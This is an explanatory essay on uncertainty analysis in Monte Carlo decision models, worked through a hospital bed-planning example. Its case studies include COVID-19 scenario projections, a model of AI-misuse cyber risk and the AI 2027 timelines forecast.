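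Klein and colleagues gave each type of decision its own stream of random numbers, restarted the streams at a known point in each time step, and assigned every simulated person a fixed place in them. Compared with sharing only a seed, this cut the number of simulations needed to estimate the deaths prevented by a factor of 38 when the programme reached 10% of births, and by a factor of 3 when it reached 90%. The reduction is largest for small changes because the two simulated populations stay nearly identical. In a model of HIV prevention, the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted fell by a factor of 24 over five years but only 1.4 over fifty, by which time the programme had affected almost everyone.

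The alignment also removed absurd results. With only a shared seed, some pairs of simulations showed the childbirth programme causing deaths, although the model included no way for it to do so. A hospital that shares a sample library between its models gets the same alignment for every input in the library.

### The optimizer's curse

Once the hospital has picked the option with the lowest simulated cost, that cost is probably too low. Every estimate contains some error, and an option is more likely to come out cheapest if its cost was underestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the lowest estimate cannot exceed the lowest of the true averages.

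Smith and Winkler illustrated it with three options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. They define disappointment as the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. The figures below are from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

| Gap between the options' true values | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
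|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The 2006 paper gave the disappointment for a gap of 1 as 0.22, less than half the true figure, because of an error in its simulation. A consultant noticed the error.

The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, and this effect, called the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of options. When the options are equally good, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard errors with three options, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. An analyst who searches hundreds of combinations of choices should therefore expect the highest estimate to be too high.

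Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the option with the best estimate is still sensible if the estimates are equally reliable. The harm comes later, when someone uses that option's estimate to set a budget or to decide whether the whole project is worthwhile.

When the error comes only from too few runs, correcting it takes little computing. Suppose the hospital simulates 20 duty rosters with 1,000 separate runs each, and every roster's true cost is 334.5 units. The standard error is 3.3 units, so the roster that looks cheapest will appear to cost about 6 units less than it does. Simulating that roster again with fresh draws gives an unbiased estimate, because the new draws weren't used to choose it.

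New simulation draws do not correct errors in the evidence behind the model. Suppose ten departments each propose a scheme to save money and estimate its saving from a small trial. The true savings average 10 units with a standard deviation of 5, and the trials' errors have a standard deviation of 10. On average, the scheme with the highest estimate will have an estimated saving of about 27 units and a true saving of about 13.

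Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst pulls each estimate towards what schemes of this kind usually achieve, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

adjusted saving = m + (estimate − m) × t² / (t² + e²)

Here m is the average true saving, t is the standard deviation of true savings and e is the standard deviation of the trial's error. For these schemes the fraction is 25/125, or 0.2, so an estimate of 27 becomes 13.4. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking if all the trials are equally reliable, but it can reverse the ranking if they aren't. For example, an estimate of 25 with e = 10 falls to 13, while an estimate of 18 from a larger trial with e = 3 falls only to about 16.

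The difficulty is knowing m and t. The analyst can estimate them from the ten proposals, an approach called hierarchical Bayes, but ten noisy estimates give little information about how much the true savings vary. In 2007, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu proposed a second method, the parametric bootstrap. The analyst treats the estimates as the truth, simulates new data from them, repeats the choice many times and measures how much the winners are overrated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction for estimating the winner's value differs from the best one for limiting regret about which option won.

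Both remedies assume that the estimates are right on average before anyone chooses between them, which isn't true when the model has a systematic error. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a scheme for placing refugees in cities, closely resembling a real one, in which no way of assigning people could raise employment above random placement. They used a standard method that fits a model to past placements, finds the best assignments according to that model, and then scores them with the same model. It estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real schemes run from 22 to 75%.

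Using separate data for choosing and for scoring did not reliably prevent such false gains, even with an accurate and well-calibrated model. A model can be slightly wrong in ways that hardly show on past data, and an optimiser moves people to the places where those errors look like benefits. Of 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on a model in this way. Bastani and colleagues recommend evidence that does not depend on the model, such as the outcomes of past cases whose random assignment matched what the new policy would have chosen. The researchers behind one of the refugee schemes have since produced estimates of that kind, which support real gains.

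This largely does not affect the hospital's choice between 260, 284 and 300 beds. All three options share the same model of demand, so an error in the median stay raises or lowers their costs together. Such an error can still lead to the wrong number of beds, but it does not favour one option by chance.

### Which inputs drive the spread

Analysts often want to know which uncertain input matters most so they can study it further. The usual method varies one input at a time, which misses interactions between inputs, just as it does between scenario factors. Raising only admissions to their 90th percentile gives a demand of 310 beds, and raising only length of stay gives 291, so neither change causes a shortage with 340 beds. Raising both gives a demand of 376, a shortage of 36 beds.

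Sensitivity indices avoid this problem because they use runs in which every input varies. Each input has two. The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that the input explains on its own:

first-order index = Var(average of Y given the input) / Var(Y)

It is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone fixed the input. The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

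total index = average of Var(Y given all the other inputs) / Var(Y)

If the total index is well above the first-order index, the input takes part in interactions (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025). For the hospital, both depend on which result the managers care about:

| Result | Admissions: first-order | Admissions: total | Stay: first-order | Stay: total |
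|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of demand | 64% | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| Demand in beds | 63% | 65% | 35% | 37% |
| Whether demand exceeds 340 beds | 34% | 85% | 15% | 66% |

The logarithms of the two inputs add, so there are no interactions in the first row, and the shares are 0.04 and 0.0225 divided by 0.0625. In the last row, about half the variance comes from the combination of a busy day with long stays. The total indices add up to more than 100% because this half is counted in both. An analyst who saw only the 15% might wrongly conclude that length of stay hardly affects the risk. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) therefore uses the total index to decide whether an input is unimportant.

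Ilya Sobol', who devised the evenly spread points, also showed how to estimate both indices by Monte Carlo simulation. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) lists several later versions, including one by Michiel Jansen, which works as follows:

1. Draw two independent tables of input values, each with N rows and one column for every input.
2. For each input, copy the first table but take that input's column from the second.
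3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. Compare the results of the first table with those of the copy, row by row. The rows differ only in the one input, so half the average squared difference, divided by the variance of the output, is its total index.
5. Compare the second table with the copy in the same way. These rows share only the one input, so subtracting the answer from 1 gives the first-order index.

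With k inputs, this takes N × (k + 2) runs. *Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* (2020) applied a design of this type to a model with 17 parameters, so each of the N rows requires 19 runs.

Kozlova and colleagues use an estimator that needs no runs beyond those the analyst already has. It sorts the runs by one input, cuts them into bins and averages the result in each bin. The input's index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the results. They cite tests in which the estimator did well with as few as 100 runs. But with 100 runs in ten bins, chance alone gives an irrelevant input an index of about 9%, so small samples call for caution.

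The estimator also works with dependent inputs, but the indices then overlap because knowing one input reveals something about the other. If admissions and stays had a correlation of 0.5, admissions would explain 82% of the variance of log demand and stays would explain 68%.

### The AI-misuse cyber risk models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They looked for a dominant unknown but did not find one. Each model calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, such as gaining access and moving through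 the network.

They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, from reports of past attacks. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve specific tasks on two hacking benchmarks. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine human experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. This one scenario took 50 such estimates from each person, so a language model playing five different experts supplied the figures for the other eight scenarios.

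In each Monte Carlo run, the program picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, so the result is a mixture over experts. This keeps together the views of someone who is pessimistic about everything. Drawing each factor from a different expert would let one expert's pessimism about one factor cancel another's optimism about a different factor.

Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta index to find which factor contributed most to the uncertainty. The index measures how much the whole distribution of damage changes, on average, when one factor is known. It suits damage figures better than a share of variance, because a few enormous losses can dominate the variance. The four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in all nine scenarios and at every level of AI ability. No single factor explained most of the increase in damage due to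 AI across the scenarios either, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

Part of this result probably follows from the structure of the models. When an output is the product of four factors with similarly wide distributions, each factor contributes about a quarter of the variance of the output's logarithm. A factor would stand out only if the experts had been far less sure about it than about the others. Most of the ranges also came from the language model, which gave narrower ranges than the experts did. In the one scenario that both assessed, the experts estimated a much larger increase in damage than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large.

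Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their "state of the art" also dates from October 2025, and AI systems have since improved well beyond it. The models still show that the specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

### What it would be worth to know

A sensitivity index ranks inputs by their effect on the result, whether or not that effect could change the choice. For example, suppose a hospital's heating bill is uncertain but the same for every number of beds. The bill may account for much of the variance in total cost, but learning it would not change how many beds to choose.

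The value of information measures an unknown's effect on the choice as the most a decision-maker should pay to learn it before deciding (*Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, 2012). If the hospital knew each day's demand in advance, it would staff exactly that many beds, at an average cost of 247.6 units a day. Without that knowledge, its lowest possible average cost is 332.4 units. Perfect knowledge of demand is therefore worth 84.8 units a day, and no forecast or study of demand can be worth more.

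The hospital can calculate the same figure for each input separately. Knowing admissions alone would be worth 35 units and knowing length of stay alone 18, which add up to much less than 85. Each is more useful once the other is known, because uncertainty about one limits the benefit of knowing the other.

But in autumn, nobody can know how many patients will be admitted on each winter day. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends counting only the uncertainty that more evidence could reduce. In the hospital's two-loop simulation, the only such uncertainty was this winter's general level of admissions, which had a log standard deviation of 0.16. Learning that level exactly would be worth about 21 units a day, so the hospital can refuse a forecasting service priced at 30 units a day, however accurate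 it is. A forecast that removed half of the level's variance would be worth about 10.

An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation already contains what this calculation needs, provided the analyst applied all the options to the same draws:

1. Find the option with the lowest average cost over all runs.
2. For each option, plot the cost of every run against the input in question, and fit a smooth curve through the points.
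3. In each run, read off which option's curve is lowest at that value of the input.
4. Average the simulated costs of the options picked in step 3, and subtract the result from the average cost of the option found in step 1.

Straub and colleagues prefer this to averaging the heights of the curves, because an error in a curve then affects only the choice of option, not the costs.

They also found that a sensitivity index does measure an input's importance to the choice when the cost of a wrong capacity rises with the square of the error, equally for too much and too little capacity. An input's share of the value of perfect information then equals its first-order index. The hospital's costs don't follow this pattern, and admissions account for 63% of the variance of demand but 42% of the value of perfect information about it.

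An uncertain input can strongly affect a model's results without affecting which option is best. Switzerland had three candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository, and one of 13 criteria for comparing them was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. At every site, that probability depended strongly on how fast the rock is rising, but one site, Nördlich Lägern, had the lowest probability at every plausible rate. Knowing the rate would therefore not have changed which site ranked best on erosion. The same was true of every other uncertain input, so the planners did not need to study those inputs further for this comparison. The result applies only to erosion, and only within the ranges the experts had given.

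Straub and colleagues' other case is a basin in Bavaria to hold floodwater from the Danube. In an intermediate version of the model, the basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent about €48.5 million of damage over a century. The largest of the three uncertainties they report was the indirect damage from floods, such as lost business. It had a first-order index of 0.34, and knowing it was worth at most €215,000. The height of the dikes had an index of 0.05, and knowing it was worth about €200.

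These values assumed that the planners discounted future benefits at 2% a year. At 1%, the basin's net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the value of knowing any input fell almost to zero, because nothing the planners could learn would make them reject the basin. Information was worth most at about 2.5%, where the benefits barely covered the cost. The sensitivity indices were the same at every rate.

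## How can one tell whether the simulated uncertainty is right?

Staffing 284 beds is the hospital's cheapest choice only if actual demand exceeds 284 on a quarter of days. More simulation runs cannot confirm this, so the hospital has to compare its predictions with the demand that later occurs, and it needs many predictions to learn much from the comparison.

### Counting the misses

Probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. Of the days when a hospital estimates a 20% chance of a shortage, about 20% should have one. The corresponding measure for ranges is interval coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the actual result. The hospital's 90% interval for a day's demand runs from 159 to 362 beds, so demand should fall outside it on about 10% of days.

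Suppose the hospital has checked 20 such intervals on unrelated occasions. It should expect two misses, but chance alone can produce more. The probability of exactly k misses is

C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of 20. Adding up these probabilities gives the second column below. The last two columns show the same calculation for intervals that are narrower than they should be.

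| Misses in 20 checks | Chance if intervals contain 90% of results | If they contain 80% | If they contain 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 79% | 96% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% | 89% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 37% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 20% | 58% |

If the hospital's 90% intervals are accurate, five or more of 20 results will fall outside them only 4.3% of the time, so five misses are too many by the usual 5% standard. Fewer than five misses are only weak evidence that the intervals are accurate. If the intervals really contain only 80% of results, misses are twice as common as the hospital planned for, yet a test with 20 checks detects this only 37% of the time. A similar test with 200 checks would detect it about 99% of the time.

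These figures assume that the checks are independent, but ninety days in one winter provide only one check of how well the hospital judged that winter's overall level of admissions.

A forecaster can also achieve perfect coverage with useless intervals, for example by stating "0 to 10,000 beds" nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow range the tenth time. The interval score prevents this by penalising width as well as misses:

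score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

α is the share of results that should fall outside the interval, so the multiplier, 2/α, is 20 for a 90% interval. An interval from 200 to 300 beds scores 100 if demand is 250. If demand is 310, which is 10 beds above the interval, it scores 100 + 20 × 10 = 300. An interval from 180 to 320 scores 140 in both cases. Lower scores are better, and over many days forecasters get the lowest average by giving intervals that match what they believe. The weighted interval score combines the scores of several intervals, from narrow to wide.

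### Scoring what-if projections

The hospital's grid of scenarios gave a 37% chance of needing more than 340 beds if a severe variant arrives. Only a winter with a severe variant can test that figure. If each winter has a 20% chance of a severe variant, ten years will contain two such winters on average, with an 11% chance of none. A winter with both a severe variant and low vaccination has a 5% chance, so it comes about once in 20 years. Someone also has to decide whether a winter was close enough to the scenario to count.

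A projection can miss because its assumptions did not come true or because the model was wrong about what would follow from them. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two causes. The hub merged projections from several modelling teams into mixtures and released 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

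Nearly every round paired two factors and set each at two levels, which made four scenarios. One factor might be vaccination coverage, at 70% or 80%, and the other how easily a new variant spreads. The organisers usually chose the two levels so that the true value would fall between them. Howerton and colleagues could check this for 19 of the 28 factors, and the true value fell between the levels for 14 of those 19.

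New variants caused more trouble. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant not included in the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub left one further round unreleased because Omicron emerged after the organisers had fixed that round's scenarios.

To decide which projections to score, Howerton and colleagues first dropped every week after an unanticipated variant had reached half of national infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants came closest to what happened. That left 292 weeks, and in 173 of them two scenarios were close enough to share the weight equally. Less than a third of all the combinations of scenario and week could be scored. The results for those were:

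| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results inside the 95% interval, merged projection | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Results inside the 95% interval, typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to a "no change" forecast | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The last two rows compare weighted interval scores, so a figure below 1 means that the merged projection did better.

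Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage as near its target, which is generous. A well-calibrated 95% interval misses about one result in 20, but these missed about one in five. Intervals from single models missed more than half.

The "no change" forecast assumes that the latest weekly figure will persist, with the variation seen in the past. Beating it shows that the hub added something, but in at least one round the hub's score for cases was more than three times as bad. The four-week forecasts came from a different project and used data that did not exist when the hub made its projections, so doing worse than them is not a serious fault. The comparison also favoured the hub, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the best-matching scenarios after the event, while a forecaster has no other scenarios to choose from.

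The hub was less good at predicting when the epidemic would change direction. Its median projection was right 43% of the time about whether weekly figures were rising, flat or falling, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of the weeks in which figures rose, which is when a hospital most needs warning.

Scoring only the scenarios closest to reality should isolate the models' own errors, but it did so imperfectly. If the models were well calibrated, those scenarios should have given the best projections, and they did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with less accurate assumptions scored better, so some projections were right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues suggest that the teams could run a cleaner test by rerunning their models with the assumptions that turned out to be true, which would test the models separately from the teams'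 ability to imagine the future.

Accurate assumptions did not guarantee accurate projections. The scenarios for the Delta variant correctly bracketed how easily the virus would spread, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues blame several things that the scenarios did not vary, including unexpectedly fast waning of vaccine protection and changes in people's behaviour. The scenarios in a later round varied waning, and their values agreed with subsequent research, but the projections were still poor. Some models gave very different results depending on the exact path by which immunity declined, even when its average duration and lowest level were the same.

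### When the form of the model is in doubt

Sensitivity to the shape of a curve is an example of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the model. Sampling the inputs does not reveal this uncertainty, because every run uses the same form.

The hospital's model has this problem too. Suppose every patient stays exactly six days, so that daily admissions are the only uncertain input. Multiplying one day's admissions by six gives a 4.1% chance of needing more than 340 beds. But the patients in the hospital on Friday arrived over the past six days, so the model should add up six separate days of admissions. If admissions on different days are independent, busy and quiet days partly cancel, and the chance falls below one in 10,000. If part of the variation instead comes from a general level of admissions that lasts all winter, as in the two-loop simulation, the chance is about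 2%.

The distribution of a single day's admissions is the same in all three calculations. Multiplication is a good approximation for swings that last for weeks, such as an influenza wave, but a bad one for a single busy day.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

A dispute about forecasts of AI progress shows how much a model's form can matter when there is little data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become far more capable than people during 2027. An accompanying Monte Carlo model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

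One version of the model extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the time that skilled people need for the tasks that a system can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. Each run drew the horizon's current doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months, the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and a type of growth. The growth was faster than exponential with a probability of 45%, exponential with 45%, and slower than exponential with 10%.

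In the faster-than-exponential runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. That 10% was the same in every run, and so was the starting horizon of 15 minutes. With the median doubling time, and before any allowance for AI speeding up AI research, the two main types of growth give these horizons:

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
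| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The infinity comes from adding up the doubling times. If the first takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, all of them together take

T + Td + Td² + … = T/(1 − d)

With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, that is 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. A system that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then pass every longer horizon in the last month. This behaviour was one of the main targets of a long critique of the model, published in June 2025 by a physicist who writes as titotal.

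The draws still mattered somewhat, since a doubling time of six months moves the point where the curve reaches infinity to 60 months. But the curve made the result insensitive to one of the largest unknowns, the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Raising that requirement from 64 hours to 9,900 adds about 33 months if the doubling time is constant, but only about 10 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

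The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the curve but conceded several errors. On the objection about nanoseconds, it replied that a system with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. This is reasonable, and it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time are dependent inputs, so changing one alone gives meaningless results.

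The group's main argument for the curve is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite horizon. If such a system is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group now thinks that the 45% probability it gave this kind of growth was too low. The argument is sound, but it does not establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated the strength by intuition. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a 7% reduction and after 15 months with a 30% reduction.

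Running the model backwards, which forecasters call backcasting, exposed a mistake. In the model, AI tools already made AI research 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the program used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to use the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and that gives a speed of 1.87. For past years, the faulty program produced speeds below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down. The group wrote that it would have found the error if it had run this test before publishing.

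Correcting that one mistake delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, with a few small improvements, moved Lifland's median for this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model with median inputs predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one did with faster-than-exponential growth. New input estimates accounted for about one of those years. About two came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research, partly because the old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and so did counting the computing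 power that experiments need. The group wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

By definition, the old model gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before its median date. The new model gave a 9% chance of arrival before that same date. The difference is a rough measure of how much the old output distribution left out.

The forecasts have since moved back towards earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, changed the date when he expected AI to automate a company's programming from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. All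 the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

The original date may therefore turn out to be nearly right. That would not show that the original model was sound, because the new forecast relies on a measured acceleration that the old model lacked, and errors in the old model's code made its date earlier.

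Titotal and the forecasters also disagree about whether anyone should act on such a model. Titotal wants models to have a strong theoretical justification or a good record on existing data before people base decisions on them, and otherwise recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answer that some decisions depend on a date even if nobody writes one down. Someone who starts law school without considering AI, for example, has in effect assumed that it will not upend the profession soon. The forecasters are right that refusing to model does not remove the assumption, but readers can give a percentage from an untested model more weight than the same guess stated as a guess. The forecasters have since added a warning that their forecast relies substantially on intuition.

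### Using several models

One remedy for structural uncertainty is to run models of different forms and merge their outputs. In the COVID-19 hub, merging raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from about 40% to about 80%. The remaining misses probably come largely from errors that the models shared. If every team overlooks how fast vaccine protection wanes, averaging their outputs does not correct the error.

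The AI Futures Project adopted this remedy in August 2026, when it began estimating the date of automated programming in three ways and combining the results with weights. The three ways extrapolate METR's time horizon, the revenue of AI companies, and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. The third can be worked out by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

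All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than three independent models would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, including its account of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement does not test that part.

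### Testing on past data

Backcasting is good at finding mistakes, as the AI 2027 model showed, but poor at choosing between models that all fit past data. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, ran an epidemic simulation under different assumptions about four uncertain characteristics of the virus and the disease. Several sets of assumptions produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different estimates of how many people had been infected or were immune, which determines how much of the epidemic is still to come.

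The hospital could face the same ambiguity. If it had recorded only the number of occupied beds, an average of 240 could mean 40 admissions a day with six-day stays or 30 a day with eight-day stays. Both match the records, but shortening every stay by a day would free 40 beds in the first case and 30 in the second.

A model can also reproduce events that it could not have predicted. In the summer of 2020, Cornell University used a simulation to decide whether to reopen its campus. According to *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, the model could produce the kinds of infection curve seen over the following year. But its predictions were sensitive to some inputs that nobody had accurately measured among students. The modellers therefore ran the simulation with 2,000 combinations of plausible input values, chosen by a Latin hypercube design. Adjusting the inputs afterwards to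 match the observed infections would have shown little about how uncertain the decision had been in June.

A fairer test is to set aside one of the hospital's ten winters, fit the model to the other nine, state a 90% interval for the missing winter, and repeat this for each winter. If the intervals are accurate and the ten checks are roughly independent, there is a 7% chance that three or more winters fall outside their intervals and a 1.3% chance that four or more do. This tests the whole procedure, including the choice of input distributions, but it cannot test how the model would handle a variant unlike any in those ten winters.

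Forecasters of one-time events can check only the intermediate steps. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately instead of by category had already given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Such checks are informative about the speed of progress so far but much less informative about the shape of the curve, since the two types of growth in the table above differ by only about 20 minutes after one year but by a factor of more than 150 after three.

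### Widening by past errors

The remaining remedy is to assume that the model is wrong in unknown ways and use its past errors to widen its intervals. If the errors in the hub's projections followed a bell curve, its 95% intervals, which contained only 79% of results, would have extended 1.25 standard deviations on each side instead of the 1.96 required. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, and a typical single model's intervals nearly four times as wide. Real errors include more extreme cases than a bell curve does, so these factors are probably too small.

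The hospital can build a forecast interval without assuming a bell curve. It finds the largest error in its forecasts of average demand over ten past winters, and extends next winter's interval that far above and below the forecast. If next winter is like a random draw from the same population as the past ten, its error is equally likely to have any rank in size among the eleven, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest. The interval therefore has about a 91% chance of containing next winter's average demand. A 99% interval of this kind would need 99 past winters.

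A new variant would break the condition that next winter resembles past ones. Past errors can also mislead about the direction of future errors. In December 2025 Lifland moved the AI Futures Project's median date for automated programming from late 2030 to mid 2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, because a similar adjustment to the previous model had looked right in hindsight. The 10th percentile was mid 2027. Less than a year later, Lifland was among the forecasters who expected AI to replace the best researchers, a harder task than programming, during 2027. Kokotajlo had responded to the same doubts in December by keeping the median and widening the range in both directions.

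## How should the results be shown to the people who decide?

Even a well-calibrated simulation helps the hospital's managers only if they read it correctly, which depends partly on how the analyst presents it. The analyst can show the same 10,000 runs of bed demand as a line of text, a chart or an animation, and each format makes some questions easy to answer and others hard.

### Six displays of the same runs

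| Display | Question it answers best | What it shows for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Average with an interval | What is typical, and how far could demand stray? | 248 beds, with a 95% interval from 147 to 392 |
| Histogram | Which outcomes are common? | The tallest bar, with 14% of days, runs from 220 to 240 beds |
| Exceedance curve | How likely is demand to pass a given limit? | 37% at 260 beds, 19% at 300, 8% at 340 |
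| Fan chart | How does the range change over time? | For each day, a band from 203 to 284 beds that holds half the outcomes, inside wider and paler bands |
| Quantile dot plot | How many chances in 20? | 7 of 20 dots above 260 beds, 4 above 300, 2 above 340 |
| Animated single outcomes | What could one day look like? | 234 beds, then 287, then 213, with a new value every half-second |

An interval does not show how the outcomes are spread inside it. A manager who assumed that every value from 147 to 392 was equally likely would put the chance of needing more than 300 beds at 38%, twice the correct figure. *MetaExplorer* (2023), a paper on a tool for combining medical and other studies, cites a series of experiments that found that many people misread intervals.

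A histogram shows the shape of the distribution, but to find the chance of needing more than 300 beds, the reader has to add up all the bars to the right of 300. The exceedance curve gives that chance directly. A manager who accepts a shortage on a quarter of days can also find 25% on the vertical axis and read off 284 beds. But the curve makes it hard to pick out the most common outcomes, which lie where it falls most steeply.

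To make a quantile dot plot, the analyst sorts the runs, cuts them into 20 equal groups and draws one dot at the middle value of each group, stacking dots that fall close together. Each dot stands for a 5% chance, so the reader can count dots instead of judging areas. The plot shows chances only in steps of 5%, so two dots above 340 beds stand for a 10% chance instead of 8.2%, and no dot shows the one day in 10,000 that needs more than 608 beds.

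Fan charts also don't show how bed demand on different days of the same winter is related. The two-loop simulation and the faulty version that redraws the winter's general level of admissions every day both give an 8.2% chance of needing more than 340 beds on any single day, so their fan charts are identical. Yet the faulty version produces almost no winters with thirty such days. An animation in which each frame draws one whole winter as a line would show the difference.

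The drawback of animation is that viewers see only a small sample of the simulated days. Someone who watches 20 single-day frames has an 18% chance of never seeing demand above 340 beds.

### What experiments have found

Kay, Kola and colleagues developed the quantile dot plot for bus passengers in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016). Phone apps usually predict a single arrival time, without showing how early or late the bus might be. The researchers surveyed users of such an app, tried several designs for small screens, and asked people to estimate probabilities from them. The variance of the estimates was about 1.15 times lower with dot plots than with density plots, which are smooth curves resembling a histogram. This is a modest gain, because the typical spread of the answers was only about 7% smaller. People were also more confident in their answers with dot plots.

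Better estimates need not lead to better decisions, so a second experiment, *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), tested decisions. People chose when to catch a bus, the program drew its arrival time at random, and they earned more if they wasted less time. With a plot of 50 dots, they made 97% of the best possible expected earnings, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information (uncertainty interval 2 to 22 points). Cumulative curves, which are exceedance curves turned upside down, did nearly as well. Both did better than text, whose benefit varied with the probability it stated.

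These participants saw the outcome of each choice and could learn from it. Hospital managers choose once a year, with little feedback, so the result may not fully apply to them. Familiarity with the chart also matters. In *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a first group of people found dot plots vaguer than density plots, but a second group, who had received an explanation, found them more concrete. An analyst who uses a dot plot should therefore write "each dot is 1 chance in 20" beside it.

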